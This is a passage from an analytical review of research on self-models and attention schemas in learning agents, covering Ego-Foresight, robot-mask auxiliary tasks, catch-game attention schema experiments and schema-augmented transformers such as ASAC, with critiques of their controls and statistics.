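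In the version based on DrQ-v2, the encoder turns a few frames of video into 2,048 numbers, of which 2,016 are scene features and 32 are agent features. A predictor uses the agent features and the next command to estimate the agent features one step later, and repeats this for up to 10 steps. A decoder then draws the future frame from the predicted agent features and the original scene features.

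Since the scene features are out of date by then, only the 32 agent features can tell the decoder what has moved. That is too few to describe every movement in the scene, so training favors the most predictable one, which is usually the robot's. The full loss is

L = L_critic + β‖x̂ − x‖²,

where x is the real future frame, x̂ is the predicted one, and β sets how much the prediction counts.

Nunes and colleagues tested Ego-Foresight on 26 simulated tasks. It performed better than DrQ-v2 on 21 of them and worse on none. They also added it to TD-MPC2, a model-based agent, and it helped on eight of ten tasks. To combine speed and performance in a single score, they compared all the agents on each task at the step where the first agent came close to the best result. Ego-Foresight scored higher than SEAR on average, even though SEAR had perfect masks from the simulator.

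Ego-Foresight processed 110 steps per second, compared with 155 for DrQ-v2 and 88 for SEAR. It would therefore need at least 29% fewer steps than DrQ-v2 to train in less time. Nunes and colleagues consider the slower processing an acceptable tradeoff in robotics.

The comparison with DrQ-v2 doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction task, because the agents also differed in other ways. The Ego-Foresight agent began with 25,000 steps of random movement, which the researchers call motor babbling, and compressed its visual features from 39,200 numbers to 2,048. When the researchers studied the settings on a door-opening task, babbling contributed meaningfully to the result. A fairer baseline would be a DrQ-v2 agent with the same babbling and compression.

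It is also unclear how well the 32 features represent the robot. In the hammer task, Nunes and colleagues measured which parts of the predicted image depended on these features. After 500,000 steps, only 18% of the dependent area lay on the robot, and that area covered only 17% of the robot. They describe these figures as merely indicative, since the results depend on the patch size and threshold. The features had also begun to include the hammer, which may explain some of the mismatch.

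Ego-Foresight can count a tool as part of the agent. Once the robot had picked up the hammer, the predictor could predict the hammer's movement along with the arm's. It did not do the same for a door that the robot pulled open, because the door's movement varied between episodes. Ego-Foresight's advantage over the baselines was larger on tasks that required tools, and Nunes and colleagues attribute this to the tool becoming part of the agent's features. If they are right, it is useful for an agent to group its body with anything else that moves predictably when it acts, a category close to Bellemare's contingent region.

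### Would labeling another object work as well?

The robot is usually the most important object in the picture, so SEAR and DEAR might help just by drawing the agent's attention to something important. A natural control would be to train the same agent with a mask of a different object, such as the kettle it has to move. Neither Gmelin and colleagues nor Pore and colleagues did this, and Nunes and colleagues did not test an agent that predicts the motion of some other object. So we don't know whether it matters that the object is the agent itself.

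Gmelin and colleagues' explanation of the benefit would apply to many objects besides the agent. An agent that learns to compress its observations tends to preserve whatever varies most, so it may lose track of its own position when its surroundings vary more than it does. They illustrate this with a simulated point that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. When the surroundings varied more than the point, a separate signal about the point reduced its average final distance from the goal from 1.35 to 1.09. When the point varied as much as its surroundings, or more, the signal made almost no difference. An agent could lose track of a small kettle on a cluttered stove in the same way, and a mask of the kettle should then help.

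The results for TED suggest the same thing. TED adds a task in which the agent judges whether frames are close together in time, and it uses no information about the robot. Pore and colleagues found that it did better than SEAR on the tasks with distracting backgrounds, where telling the robot from its surroundings should be especially useful. An agent can evidently learn to ignore an irrelevant background without a label for its own body.

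One result from Ego-Foresight is weak evidence on the other side. Performance fell when Nunes and colleagues increased the number of agent features, possibly because the predictor began to model other parts of the scene as well as the robot. If so, predicting the agent alone may work better than predicting more of the world. But they tested this on only one task, and adding agent features left fewer scene features, which could also explain the fall.

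Features that describe the robot can be reused in other tasks, as a body model can, even if a mask of the robot works no better than a mask of a kettle on any single task. Gmelin and colleagues trained agents on ten tasks and then on eight tasks that were new or that the agents had failed to learn. SEAR beat the baselines on many of the eight and matched the best of them on the rest. Gmelin and colleagues leave open whether SEAR's features transferred better or SEAR was just better at learning each task.

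A kitchen task would be a good way to test this. Researchers could train one agent to predict a mask of the robot, another a mask of the kettle, and a third a mask of something irrelevant, such as a cupboard. If the robot and kettle masks helped about equally and the cupboard mask didn't help, the benefit would come from labeling relevant objects. A better result with the robot mask would be harder to interpret, because a robot arm is larger than a kettle and moves more. To address this, researchers could add a second arm of the same design that the agent doesn't control and have it hand the robot its tools. The two arms would then look alike and both matter to the task. If a mask of the agent's own arm helped more than a mask of the other arm, that would be much stronger evidence that representing the self speeds up learning.

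## Does a model of attention help one agent learn to control its attention?

A robot with a narrow camera has to choose where to look, unlike an agent that sees its whole surroundings clearly. It sees one region well and the rest badly or not at all, so it has to move that region around and keep track of its position. According to attention schema theory, which Michael Graziano and colleagues at Princeton University first proposed in 2011, brains face the same problem and solve it with a model of their own attention.

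### Why attention might need a model

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition between signals in the brain. The brain processes the winning signals more deeply, and they have more influence on memory and behavior. A sudden flash can win by being intense, but the brain can also favor signals that suit its current goal. Graziano and Webb argue that the brain does this better if it has a simplified model of its own attention.

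Their argument rests on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of the body. One way to learn to reach for a cup is to try different muscle forces and repeat those that work. Another is to maintain a model of where the arm is and how it responds to the muscles. If the model is wrong, the movement goes wrong too. For example, if something pushes a person's hand closer to the cup and the body schema isn't updated, the person will reach too far and may knock the cup over.

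An outside event, such as a flash at the edge of vision, can also shift attention, and a brain that doesn't register the shift can't easily correct it. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, calls attention a virtual appendage and the attention schema an extension of the body schema. Just as the body schema leaves out bones and muscle fibers, the attention schema would leave out neurons and synapses, since the brain doesn't need those details for control. The theory also claims that the schema supplies the information behind people's belief that they are conscious. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) treats this claim as a separate step.

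The analogy doesn't establish that a model is necessary. Model-free reinforcement learning roughly consists of trying out forces and repeating the successful ones, and it can work. Researchers can test how well people control their attention in different conditions, but they can't raise a person without an attention schema, whereas they can train an artificial agent without one.

### Catching a ball through a spotlight

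In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) built an agent that plays a simple game of catch. The agent sees a 10-by-10-pixel field. A ball, a single black pixel, appears in the top row and falls one row per step, so a game lasts 10 steps. The ball moves diagonally until it is above its landing point, then drops straight down. Its starting and landing columns are random, so the agent can't tell early in the game where the ball will land.

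Noise makes the ball very hard to see. At every step, each pixel without the ball has a 50% chance of turning black. The noise doesn't affect the bottom row, which shows the agent's three-pixel paddle, or a 3-by-3 spotlight, where the agent sees perfectly. The spotlight starts over the ball. At each step, the agent moves the spotlight one pixel in any of eight directions and moves the paddle left or right.

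The attention schema is a second 10-by-10 array, in which a black 3-by-3 square marks the current position of the spotlight. It contains no information about the ball. It is an explicit self-model that the designers supplied.

At each step, the agent gains half a point if the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point if it isn't. It also gains 2 points for catching the ball or loses 2 for missing it. A perfect game therefore scores 7 points, 5 of them for tracking.

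The agent learned by deep Q-learning, a model-free method in which a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its network had three layers of 200 units, and its input included every frame of the current game so far. Wilterson and Graziano trained it on 150,000 games, tested it on separate games during training, and repeated the process with five seeds.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, they trained the agent with everything working, then filled the spotlight with noise during some of the test games. With a working spotlight, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching, which means it kept the ball in the spotlight on 85% of steps and caught 70% of balls. It did much worse with noise in the spotlight. It also did badly, with a tracking score of about 0.5 at best, when the researchers removed five noise pixels from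 random places in the field instead of clearing the spotlight. The agent had evidently learned to use the spotlight.

In the second experiment, the agent trained in the same way, but its schema array was blanked during some of the test games. Tracking and catching were both much worse in those games. This shows that the trained agent relied on the array, but not that it had needed the array to learn, since it might have learned another way if it had trained without one.

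Only the third experiment concerns learning. The researchers blanked the array from the start, so the agent could never rely on it. After the same 150,000 games, its tracking score was about 0.4, meaning it kept the ball in the spotlight on 54% of steps. The variation between seeds was tiny compared with the gap, so chance can't explain it.

The agent without a schema never reached the same level as the agent with one, so the result doesn't show how much faster an agent learns with a schema. Wilterson and Graziano accept that the agent without one might have reached that level with many more games or a larger network.

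### Was the agent handed the answer?

The schema array gives the agent the exact position of its spotlight, which an agent without the array has to find out. The experiment may therefore show only that an agent can steer something more easily when it is given that thing's position. If the researchers had hidden the paddle in noise instead, the agent would probably have caught fewer balls, but few people would count that as evidence for a theory about the body schema.

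Wilterson and Graziano anticipate this objection. They reply that a clean patch stands out in a noisy field, so the field already contains complete information about where the spotlight is. They argue that the array only repeats what the agent could have worked out, and that its 100 extra inputs might even have slowed learning.

A rough count shows how far the reply holds for a single frame. The spotlight contains at most one black pixel, the ball. A 3-by-3 patch of noise has 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns, and 10 of them have at most one black pixel. A patch of pure noise therefore looks as clean as the spotlight with probability 10/512, or about 2%. The spotlight can be in any of 64 positions, so the expected number of false matches is

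63 × 10/512 ≈ 1.2.

By this count, the spotlight is the only clean-looking patch in about 29% of frames. An agent that chose at random among the clean-looking patches would pick the spotlight 57% of the time.

The count underestimates the number of false matches, which favors the reply, because it treats the patches as independent. Patches that overlap the spotlight share some of its clean pixels, so they are more likely to look clean. This roughly doubles the number of false matches when the spotlight is in the middle of the field and the ball is at its center. A single frame therefore doesn't fully determine where the spotlight is.

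Several frames contain much more information than one. The spotlight starts over the ball, moves one pixel at a time, and should go down one row at every step. An agent that has followed this rule knows which row the spotlight is in, which leaves only seven other possible positions. Even allowing for overlaps, those positions produce only about one false match every two frames. Remembering earlier frames would reduce the agent's uncertainty further. So Wilterson and Graziano are right that a good player could do well without the array.

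But such a player would have to search for the spotlight, and this network was poorly suited to searching. Each of its units had a separate connection to every pixel, so learning to recognize a clean patch in one place didn't help it recognize one anywhere else. A convolutional network would have to learn this only once, because it applies the same detector across the whole image. The agent's memory also didn't record its moves, only what it had seen, so it couldn't add up past moves to locate the spotlight. During training, about one move in five was random. Its score still fell when the researchers filled the spotlight with noise, so it had learned to use the spotlight a little.

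The two agents therefore differed in how easily they could get at the information, and the experiment shows that this difference matters a great deal for a small network. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) interprets the result more broadly, as computational support for the central functional claim of attention schema theory. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), which also tests other architectures and groups of agents, cites it as evidence that a simple model of attention greatly improves performance. Both readings are fair if a "model of attention" can be a live display of where attention is. In the theory, however, the model is richer and also predicts how attention will move and what it will do. Wilterson and Graziano argue that their agent must have learned such predictions in its weights, building on the display, but they didn't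 look for them.

The spotlight may also not count as attention in the theory's sense. It selects some information for stronger processing, but no signals compete inside the network, and the agent moves the spotlight from outside, as it would turn a camera. The schema array does much the same job as the sensor that engineers usually add to a motorized camera to measure its angle.

A fairer test would give both agents the same inputs and train one of them to predict the spotlight's position as an auxiliary task. That agent would have to build its own attention schema from the noisy field. This could work, since Gmelin and colleagues got better results from having an agent predict the robot's mask than from supplying the mask. Giving each agent its own last move as an input would also help, because it could then calculate where the spotlight had gone.

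### A schema the agent makes for itself

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop an attention schema without being given one. They kept the second array and its black 3-by-3 square, but let the agent control the square. The square starts each game in the same position as the spotlight, and at every step the agent chooses separately whether to move each one down, down-left or down-right. The agent gets no reward for keeping the two together, so if it learns to do so, the schema is emergent.

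They also changed the learner, using PPO, the model-free algorithm from the walking experiments, with 1,000 units per layer, and removed the agent's memory of earlier frames. A perfect game was now worth 4 points for tracking and 2 for catching. The table gives the average scores over 2,000 new games and the corresponding percentages.

| Condition | Tracking score | Steps with ball in spotlight | Catching score | Balls caught |
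|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 97% | 1.73 | 93% |
| Square always marks the spotlight | 3.73 | 97% | 1.77 | 94% |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | 45% | −0.84 | 29% |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | 62% | −0.03 | 49% |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | 40% | −0.89 | 28% |

The agent that controlled its own square did as well as one with a hard-wired schema like Wilterson and Graziano's. The agent trained without a square hardly learned to play. It caught 29% of balls, while a paddle that covers three of the ten columns would catch about 30% by luck.

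To find out what the square represented, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to work out the spotlight's position from different inputs. With 64 possible positions, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy field alone | 60% |
| Square alone | 61% |
| Square alone, moving at random | 40% |
| Noisy field and square | 81% |

Accuracy with the field alone was 60%, close to the 57% that the rough count predicts for a player who picks among clean-looking patches. This also confirms that a player often can't be sure where the spotlight is from a single frame. Adding the square removed about half of the errors.

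The square was often in a different column from the spotlight. Piefke and colleagues conclude that a rough cue is enough when the field supplies some of the information the agent needs. This fits Graziano and Webb's idea that a sketchy schema can still be useful.

However, the designers contributed a good deal to this emergent schema. They made the square the same size as the spotlight, gave it the same three moves, and started it in the right place. Even when the square moved at random, the agent reached 40% accuracy, presumably because the square started in the right place and always moved down in step with the spotlight. Accuracy rose to 61% when the agent chose the square's moves. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge these constraints and suggest giving the agent an unstructured resource to see whether a schema still develops.

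The paper also doesn't show whether agents learn faster when given a schema than when they develop their own. The agent that controlled its square trained for 5,797 epochs, or rounds of training, but there is no matching figure for the agent with the hard-wired schema. Rewarding attention directly made learning much faster. In preliminary tests without this tracking reward, agents scored only about 1.25 at catching after 80,000 epochs.

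### When does the schema help?

Piefke and colleagues repeated the experiment at different noise levels and measured how much the agent's score fell at each level when the square moved at random. The same rough count as before gives the number of patches that would look as clean as the spotlight.

| Chance that a pixel turns black | Expected false matches | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 379 |
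| 0.25 | 19 | 11,486 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5,797 |
| 0.75 | less than 0.01 | 5,090 |
| 1 | 0 | 222 |

The square mattered least at the extremes of noise. With no noise, the agent can see the ball anywhere, so it doesn't need to know where the spotlight is. With maximum noise, the whole field is black except for the spotlight, so the spotlight is obvious. In both cases the agent learned quickly. The square was most useful at intermediate noise levels, where the agent needs the spotlight but has trouble finding it. Piefke and colleagues conclude that an attention schema is useful when an agent can't infer the state of its attention from what it sees.

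The details fit this explanation less well. The square added most to the accuracy of locating the spotlight when the chance of a black pixel was 0.25, as expected from the number of false matches. But randomizing the square did the most damage at 0.5. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each level, so the difference could be due to chance. Uncertainty about the spotlight also can't be the only reason the game is slow to learn. At 0.75 there are almost no false matches, yet the agent still needed 5,090 epochs.

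### Was the square a memory?

The agent had no memory apart from the square, so the square could have helped by recording something about the past. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) studied such agents in *The act of remembering*. They define an external memory by its possible states, the actions that change it, the rule for how they do so, and its starting state. The agent sees the memory's current state along with everything else it observes. The square meets this definition because its states are its positions, the agent changes it with three moves, and it starts in the same position as the spotlight.

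In one of their examples, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. Pressing a button turns the force off, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is on. An agent that reacts only to the current screen can't play this game perfectly. If it can set a single bit and see that bit at the next step, it can record that it has pressed the button. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an earlier version of the same idea, in which the agent's actions set memory bits that become part of its next input.

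An external memory can't lower the best score an agent could achieve, because the agent is free to ignore it. But Toro Icarte and colleagues found that agents struggled to learn to use bits they could set however they liked. They did better with a memory that could store only things they had seen. The square is also restricted, since it starts in the right place and moves at most one column per step. This may be one reason the agent learned to use it.

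Visible traces can also replace internal memory when an agent isn't trying to record anything. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A simple agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action earned more reward than one that had 64 but couldn't see the path.

The square could be both a memory and an attention schema. An agent that knows where its spotlight is can track the ball without a memory. It can see the ball inside the spotlight and center the spotlight's next position on the ball's current column. The ball moves by at most one column per step, so it will still be inside. This explains how the agent with the hard-wired schema could do so well without remembering anything. An agent that isn't given its spotlight's position could use a memory to record where the spotlight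 has been, and that record would be a simple attention schema.

But the square could instead have recorded the ball's position. The ball was in the spotlight on 97% of steps, so it was almost always within one column of the spotlight's center, and knowing where the ball was would roughly reveal where the spotlight was. Piefke and colleagues report how well the square predicts the spotlight's position but not how well it predicts the ball's.

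The square could also have helped the agent by showing which row the ball and the spotlight were in. All three move down one row at every step, so the square shows the row even when it moves sideways at random. Knowing the row would cut the possible positions of the spotlight from 64 to 8. The scores are consistent with this explanation. An agent whose square started moving at random after training still kept the ball in its spotlight on 62% of steps, compared with 45% for an agent trained without a square. Some of the square's benefit may therefore have nothing to do with modeling attention.

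Three controls would help separate these explanations. One agent could train from the start with a square that only moves straight down, to measure how much the square helps as a clock. Another could have an ordinary internal memory instead of a square, as Piefke and colleagues suggest. In an agent that has already learned to use the square, experimenters could nudge the spotlight one column sideways while keeping the ball inside it. The square would be tracking attention if the agent then moved it to match the spotlight, and recording the ball's position if it stayed with the ball.

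Wilterson and Graziano's third experiment is some evidence that memory alone isn't enough to control attention. Their agent could consult every earlier frame of the game, yet it kept the ball in its spotlight on only 54% of steps. But it had a much smaller network than Piefke's agents and used a different learning algorithm, so the two results are hard to combine.

### Larger tasks

Engineers have often given this information to agents that choose where to look. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) trained agents to play a similar catching game on a 24-by-24 screen, where they saw only a 6-by-6 region in full detail. Each agent received the region's coordinates as one of its inputs, and its recurrent network could carry information from one step to the next. The best agent learned to follow the ball without being rewarded for tracking it, and caught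 about 85% of balls after up to 20 million frames of training. Mnih and colleagues didn't test an agent without the coordinates, so their result doesn't show how much the coordinates contributed.

An older design came closer to the predictive part of an attention schema. *Learning to Generate Artificial Fovea Trajectories for Target Detection* (1991) describes a system with a small movable region of sharp vision. The system learned a model of how the region's input changed over time, and the network that moved the region used this model to learn how to reach a target and follow it when it moved.

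In *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, Shang and Ryoo (2023) studied agents that chose both what to do and where to look in Atari games and simulated robot arm tasks. They considered it reasonable to assume that an agent knows where it is looking, because it controls the view. In the robot tasks, they compared two kinds of memory for recent images. One used the known camera position to align old images with the current view, and the other left the network to relate the images by itself.

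| Task | Score without alignment | Score with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 58.5 | 74.1 |
| Opening a door | 266.9 | 291.0 |
| Fitting a nut | 108.6 | 65.2 |
| Lifting a block | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Stacking blocks | 31.5 | 32.4 |

Using the camera's position helped with wiping and, to a lesser extent, with the door. It made little difference with the blocks, and the agent did much worse with it at fitting the nut. Each task had only three seeds, so some of these differences may be noise. But the benefit is clearly less consistent than in the catching game, where the agent played well if it knew the spotlight's position and could hardly play otherwise.

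Shang and Ryoo got a larger and more reliable improvement from a model of the agent's actions. Like Choi and colleagues, they trained a network to infer the agent's last action from two successive views. The agent then lost reward when its views made the action hard to infer, which encouraged it to look where the effects of its own actions were visible. This raised the score on 26 Atari games from 0.42 to 0.81, on a scale where a standard agent that sees the whole screen scores 1. The network is a kind of self-model, but it models what the agent did rather than what it attended to. Shang and Ryoo suggest that future agents could also earn reward for views that help predict other objects. Comparing the two rewards would show whether an agent's own actions are an especially good guide to where it should look.

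## Do attention schemas help transformers and cooperating agents?

In the catching game, the agent controlled its attention from outside, as if pointing a camera. A transformer's attention is part of the network, so it gives attention schema theory a more realistic test. The theory also holds that people use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's, so an agent with an attention schema should be better at anticipating its partners. Researchers have tested transformer-style schemas on cooperation and on ordinary image and language tasks.

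### How a schema edits attention

A transformer looking at an image divides it into patches, scores how relevant each patch is, and combines the patches' contents according to those scores. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, by Dianbo Liu and colleagues, adds a recurrent network that learns to predict attention's output by minimizing

L = (h′ − h)²,

where h is the real output and h′ is the predicted one. It also produces a mask M of ones and zeros, which edits the attention scores:

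new score = old score × M.

A 1 leaves a score unchanged, and a 0 turns it off. This explicit, trained attention schema both predicts and controls attention, whereas the array in the catching game only showed where the spotlight was.

The paper compares five ways of connecting attention to the recurrent network.

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | There is no recurrent network |
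| Recurrent network first | Attention selects from the recurrent network's output |
| Attention first | The recurrent network processes what attention selects |
| Side by side | Both process the scene separately and inform the agent's choice |
| Attention schema | The recurrent network predicts attention's output and masks its scores |

Agents with each arrangement learned two games using PPO. In GhostRun, a team tries to keep randomly moving ghosts out of sight, and each agent loses a point for every ghost in the team's view and another for every step. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a 13-by-13 maze and share the reward. The researchers ran GhostRun with ten seeds and compared rewards over the last 100 of 1,000 episodes. Agents with the schema did best in both games, and in GhostRun they did best in both the training environment and an altered one. But the researchers call the results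 preliminary and the advantages "marginal". The GhostRun comparison also measured performance at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the schema made learning faster.

GhostRun may not require much cooperation. The ghosts move at random, so an agent can do most of its share by keeping them out of its own view. MazeCleaners is a better test of cooperation, because two agents that clean the same corridor waste time. A single-agent version of each game would have shown whether the schema helps more when an agent has a partner to anticipate. The paper leaves whether the schema can represent another agent's attention to future work.

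The researchers also tested versions of the schema that had no mask, applied the mask to the agent's actions, or applied it to attention's output instead of its scores. None did as well as the full schema. The only variant that rivaled it gave the agent the predicted attention output to act on. The mask therefore seems to matter, but the researchers did not test a mask without the prediction task, so an agent with a mask but no model of its attention might have done just as well.

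### Judging another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Improving How Agents Cooperate*, adapted this design to test the social prediction more directly. They trained small vision transformers to tell two kinds of object apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Networks with a schema also had to predict their own final attention, and this prediction counted for 5% of the training objective.

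Each network then acted as a sender or a receiver. The researchers recorded the sender's attention as it classified pictures, and made a copy of each recording with the scores shuffled. The receiver, which had trained on a different pair of objects, had to tell real recordings from shuffled ones. Only its last few layers could learn this task. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
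|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Each figure is an average of 27 measurements, with a standard error between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The sender's schema made the larger difference, raising accuracy by 18 points for receivers without a schema and 26 points for those with one.

The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one, but only 1.8 points, about one standard error, when the sender didn't. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a network understands attention in general better when it models its own attention. The schema may only help it understand networks of the same design.

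### Is masked attention just easier to recognize?

For senders with a schema, Farrell and colleagues recorded attention after applying the mask, so the recordings contained zeros wherever the mask had shut off a score. Shuffling keeps the number of zeros the same, so the receiver couldn't succeed by counting them, but it could have used their arrangement. For example, if the mask always shut off the patches showing the lawn behind a golf ball, the zeros would form stripes across the recording, and shuffling would break the stripes into specks. A network trained on pictures could probably learn to spot the difference.

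Senders without a schema had no such stripes. Their recordings covered 257 tokens, and standard attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight would be about 0.004. Shuffling such a faint pattern might make little difference that a receiver could detect.

Farrell and colleagues favor another explanation, that learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention more regular. This follows the suggestion by Premakumar and colleagues that networks simplify themselves when they have to predict their own activity. Both explanations could be right, but every network that predicted its attention also had a mask, so the experiment can't separate them. One useful control would keep the mask and set the weight on prediction to zero. Another would record the sender's attention before the mask changes it.

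Attention maps can become easier to interpret without a self-model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention maps highlighted the same places in every frame, whatever the cameras saw. After its developers gave the network dedicated places to put surplus attention, the maps began to follow the objects and the robot's grippers.

Learned filters can also help training by themselves. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes gates that scale parts of a transformer's signal up or down. Their average setting is about 0.12, so they suppress most of what passes through them. The gates reduced the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5% and let the network train at higher learning rates without becoming unstable. Because these gates make no predictions about attention, a mask could plausibly improve a network even if the schema's predictions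 contribute nothing.

### Ordinary image tasks

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether a schema helps with tasks that don't involve another network's attention. Networks with and without schemas classified images about equally well (p = 0.73, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 73% of the time). If a schema gave a network better control of its attention, the network should have been better at recognizing objects.

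Farrell and colleagues then froze all but the last layers of each network and retrained it on a new pair of objects, just as they had retrained the receivers to judge attention. Again, the schema made no significant difference (p = 0.46). If the schema's extra layers had given the network better general-purpose features, they should have helped here too. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to social tasks.

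These null results are as important as the positive ones because they bear more directly on whether a schema helps a network learn. However, the tests could reliably detect only large effects. Farrell and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.06 for the first test and 0.11 for the second, which are the chances of detecting a true effect as small as the one they observed. The reported statistics are consistent with 27 networks in each group. With groups of that size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 standard deviations and could easily miss one half as large.

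The tests also compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training. A network with a schema could have learned faster at first, with networks without one catching up by the end.

### Painting a picture together

In their last experiment, Farrell and colleagues had pairs of networks color in a picture. On every turn, each network chose which pixels to paint without knowing its partner's current choice, though it could see what each of them had painted before. Both received the reward

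R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels),

where overlapping pixels are those that both networks chose on the same turn. The researchers trained each type of team 15 times.

| Team | Average reward | Average overlap, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks have schemas | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One network has a schema | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither has a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

Teams with two schemas earned 16% more reward than teams with none, but their overlap was only 6% lower. Going by these averages, the reduced overlap could have raised the reward by about 6% at most, so the rest probably came from painting more new pixels. The averages cover all 50 rounds of training, so they don't separate how fast the teams learned from how well they eventually played.

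In mixed teams, the network with a schema came to paint few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues think the schema made the first network easier to predict, which let its partner paint more without overlapping. But the uneven split may have reduced overlap without any prediction. Suppose 1,000 pixels are blank and each network picks 300 at random. They should overlap on about 90. If one picks 50 and the other 550, the total is still 600, but the expected overlap falls to 27.5.

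This explanation is less convincing for teams with two schemas. After about 15 rounds, both networks in these teams began painting more, yet their overlap fell, which suggests that they had learned to coordinate. To test whether the partner in a mixed team anticipates where the schema network will paint, researchers could replace the schema network's choices with the same number of randomly placed pixels. A rise in overlap would show that the partner does. Researchers would still need to test a team with masks but no self-prediction to show that the schema's model of attention caused the improvement.

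### Compressing attention into codes

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, make a broader claim: that an attention schema helps a single transformer learn ordinary tasks faster. Their schema has no mask. It compresses the attention scores, replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and reconstructs the scores from that entry. The transformer adds the reconstructed scores to the originals and uses the sum. The full training loss is

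L = L_task + 0.01 (L_recon + L_VQ).

L_task is the error on the task, L_recon is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed scores, and L_VQ keeps the compressed scores close to the codebook's entries.

Saxena and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a range of image datasets. They report that ASAC learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a standard transformer on all of them, including when the models were trained on only part of the data. They widened the standard transformer so that both models had nearly the same number of parameters. Most of these tests used three seeds, but the test on Places365, a set of 1.8 million pictures of scenes, used only one.

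They also trained networks on several tasks at once, with a label indicating which task to perform. The standard transformer received the label with the image. ASAC could receive it with the image, in the decoder that reconstructs the scores, or in both places. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the datasets tested with three seeds.

| Dataset | Standard transformer | ASAC, label with image | ASAC, label in decoder | ASAC, label in both |
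|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 78.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Questions about shapes (Sort-of-CLEVR) | 63.2 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Objects and house numbers (CIFAR10-SVHN) | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Eye diseases (ODIR-5K) | 83.4 | 83.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 |

ASAC's 18-point gain over the standard transformer on Triangles stands out, and scores varied between seeds by only about one point. Each picture contains three clusters of dots, and the network must judge either whether they form an equilateral triangle or whether most of them are in the upper half. If the two tasks counted equally, the standard transformer could have reached its 78.7% by mastering the easier one and scoring about 57% on the other. The gain may therefore reflect one difficult task that ASAC learned and the standard transformer didn't.

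The fairest comparison uses the version of ASAC that received the label with the image, as the standard transformer did. This version scored four points higher than the standard transformer on the questions about shapes, but the standard transformer's scores there varied by more than seven points between seeds. ASAC's gain was less than one point on each of the last three datasets. Putting the label in the decoder instead lowered ASAC's score on eye diseases by about eight points.

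Other results were also mixed. Saxena and colleagues tested the networks on images altered to fool them. Against a simple one-step attack, ASAC did worse than the standard transformer on CIFAR-10 at every attack strength, but better on pictures of clothing. On two other datasets, it did better only when the attack was weak. Against a stronger attack that alters the image in several steps, it did better on all four datasets. When the networks had to learn a new dataset from few examples, ASAC did better on CIFAR-10 but had inconsistent results on house numbers.

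For language, the researchers added ASAC to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, and ran it with five seeds on six tests from the GLUE benchmark. The model gained less than one point on five of the tests. On the sixth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its score rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, or about ten more correct answers out of 277. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. On a test of judging movie reviews, Saxena and colleagues report p = 0.0001, but a standard t-test on their averages and spreads gives about 0.2.

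Tuning could also have favored ASAC. The researchers tried several settings and reported the best results, and ASAC has extra settings to adjust, such as codebook size. In the vision tests, both models used the same learning rate, which may not have suited both because the standard transformer was often about twice as wide.

### Self-model or bottleneck?

ASAC's codes describe the transformer's own attention, so they count as a self-model in a broad sense. But they only have to reconstruct the current attention scores, not predict where attention will go next. Saxena and colleagues found that ASAC used different codes for photographs of objects and for house numbers, but similar codes for the eye-disease tasks. They interpret this as the schema allocating resources by task. It could equally reflect the images, since photographs of objects look very different from house numbers, while the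 eye-disease images differ little between tasks.

The codebook is also a bottleneck, because it can pass on only a limited number of distinct patterns. Bottlenecks can help even networks that don't model themselves. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), Liu, Lamb and colleagues made the parts of a network communicate through discrete codes and found that this substantially improved generalization in several kinds of network, including transformers. Two of the researchers later worked on ASAC. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) describes a hypothesis that such codes might also reduce the data needed, because they lead parts of a network to specialize and specialized parts need fewer examples.

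ASAC may also sharpen attention for a reason unrelated to compression. If the reconstruction were perfect, adding it to the original scores would double them. A patch that scored one point higher than another would then receive 7.4 times as much weight instead of 2.7 times. An ordinary transformer can learn to sharpen its attention this way, but it might take longer.

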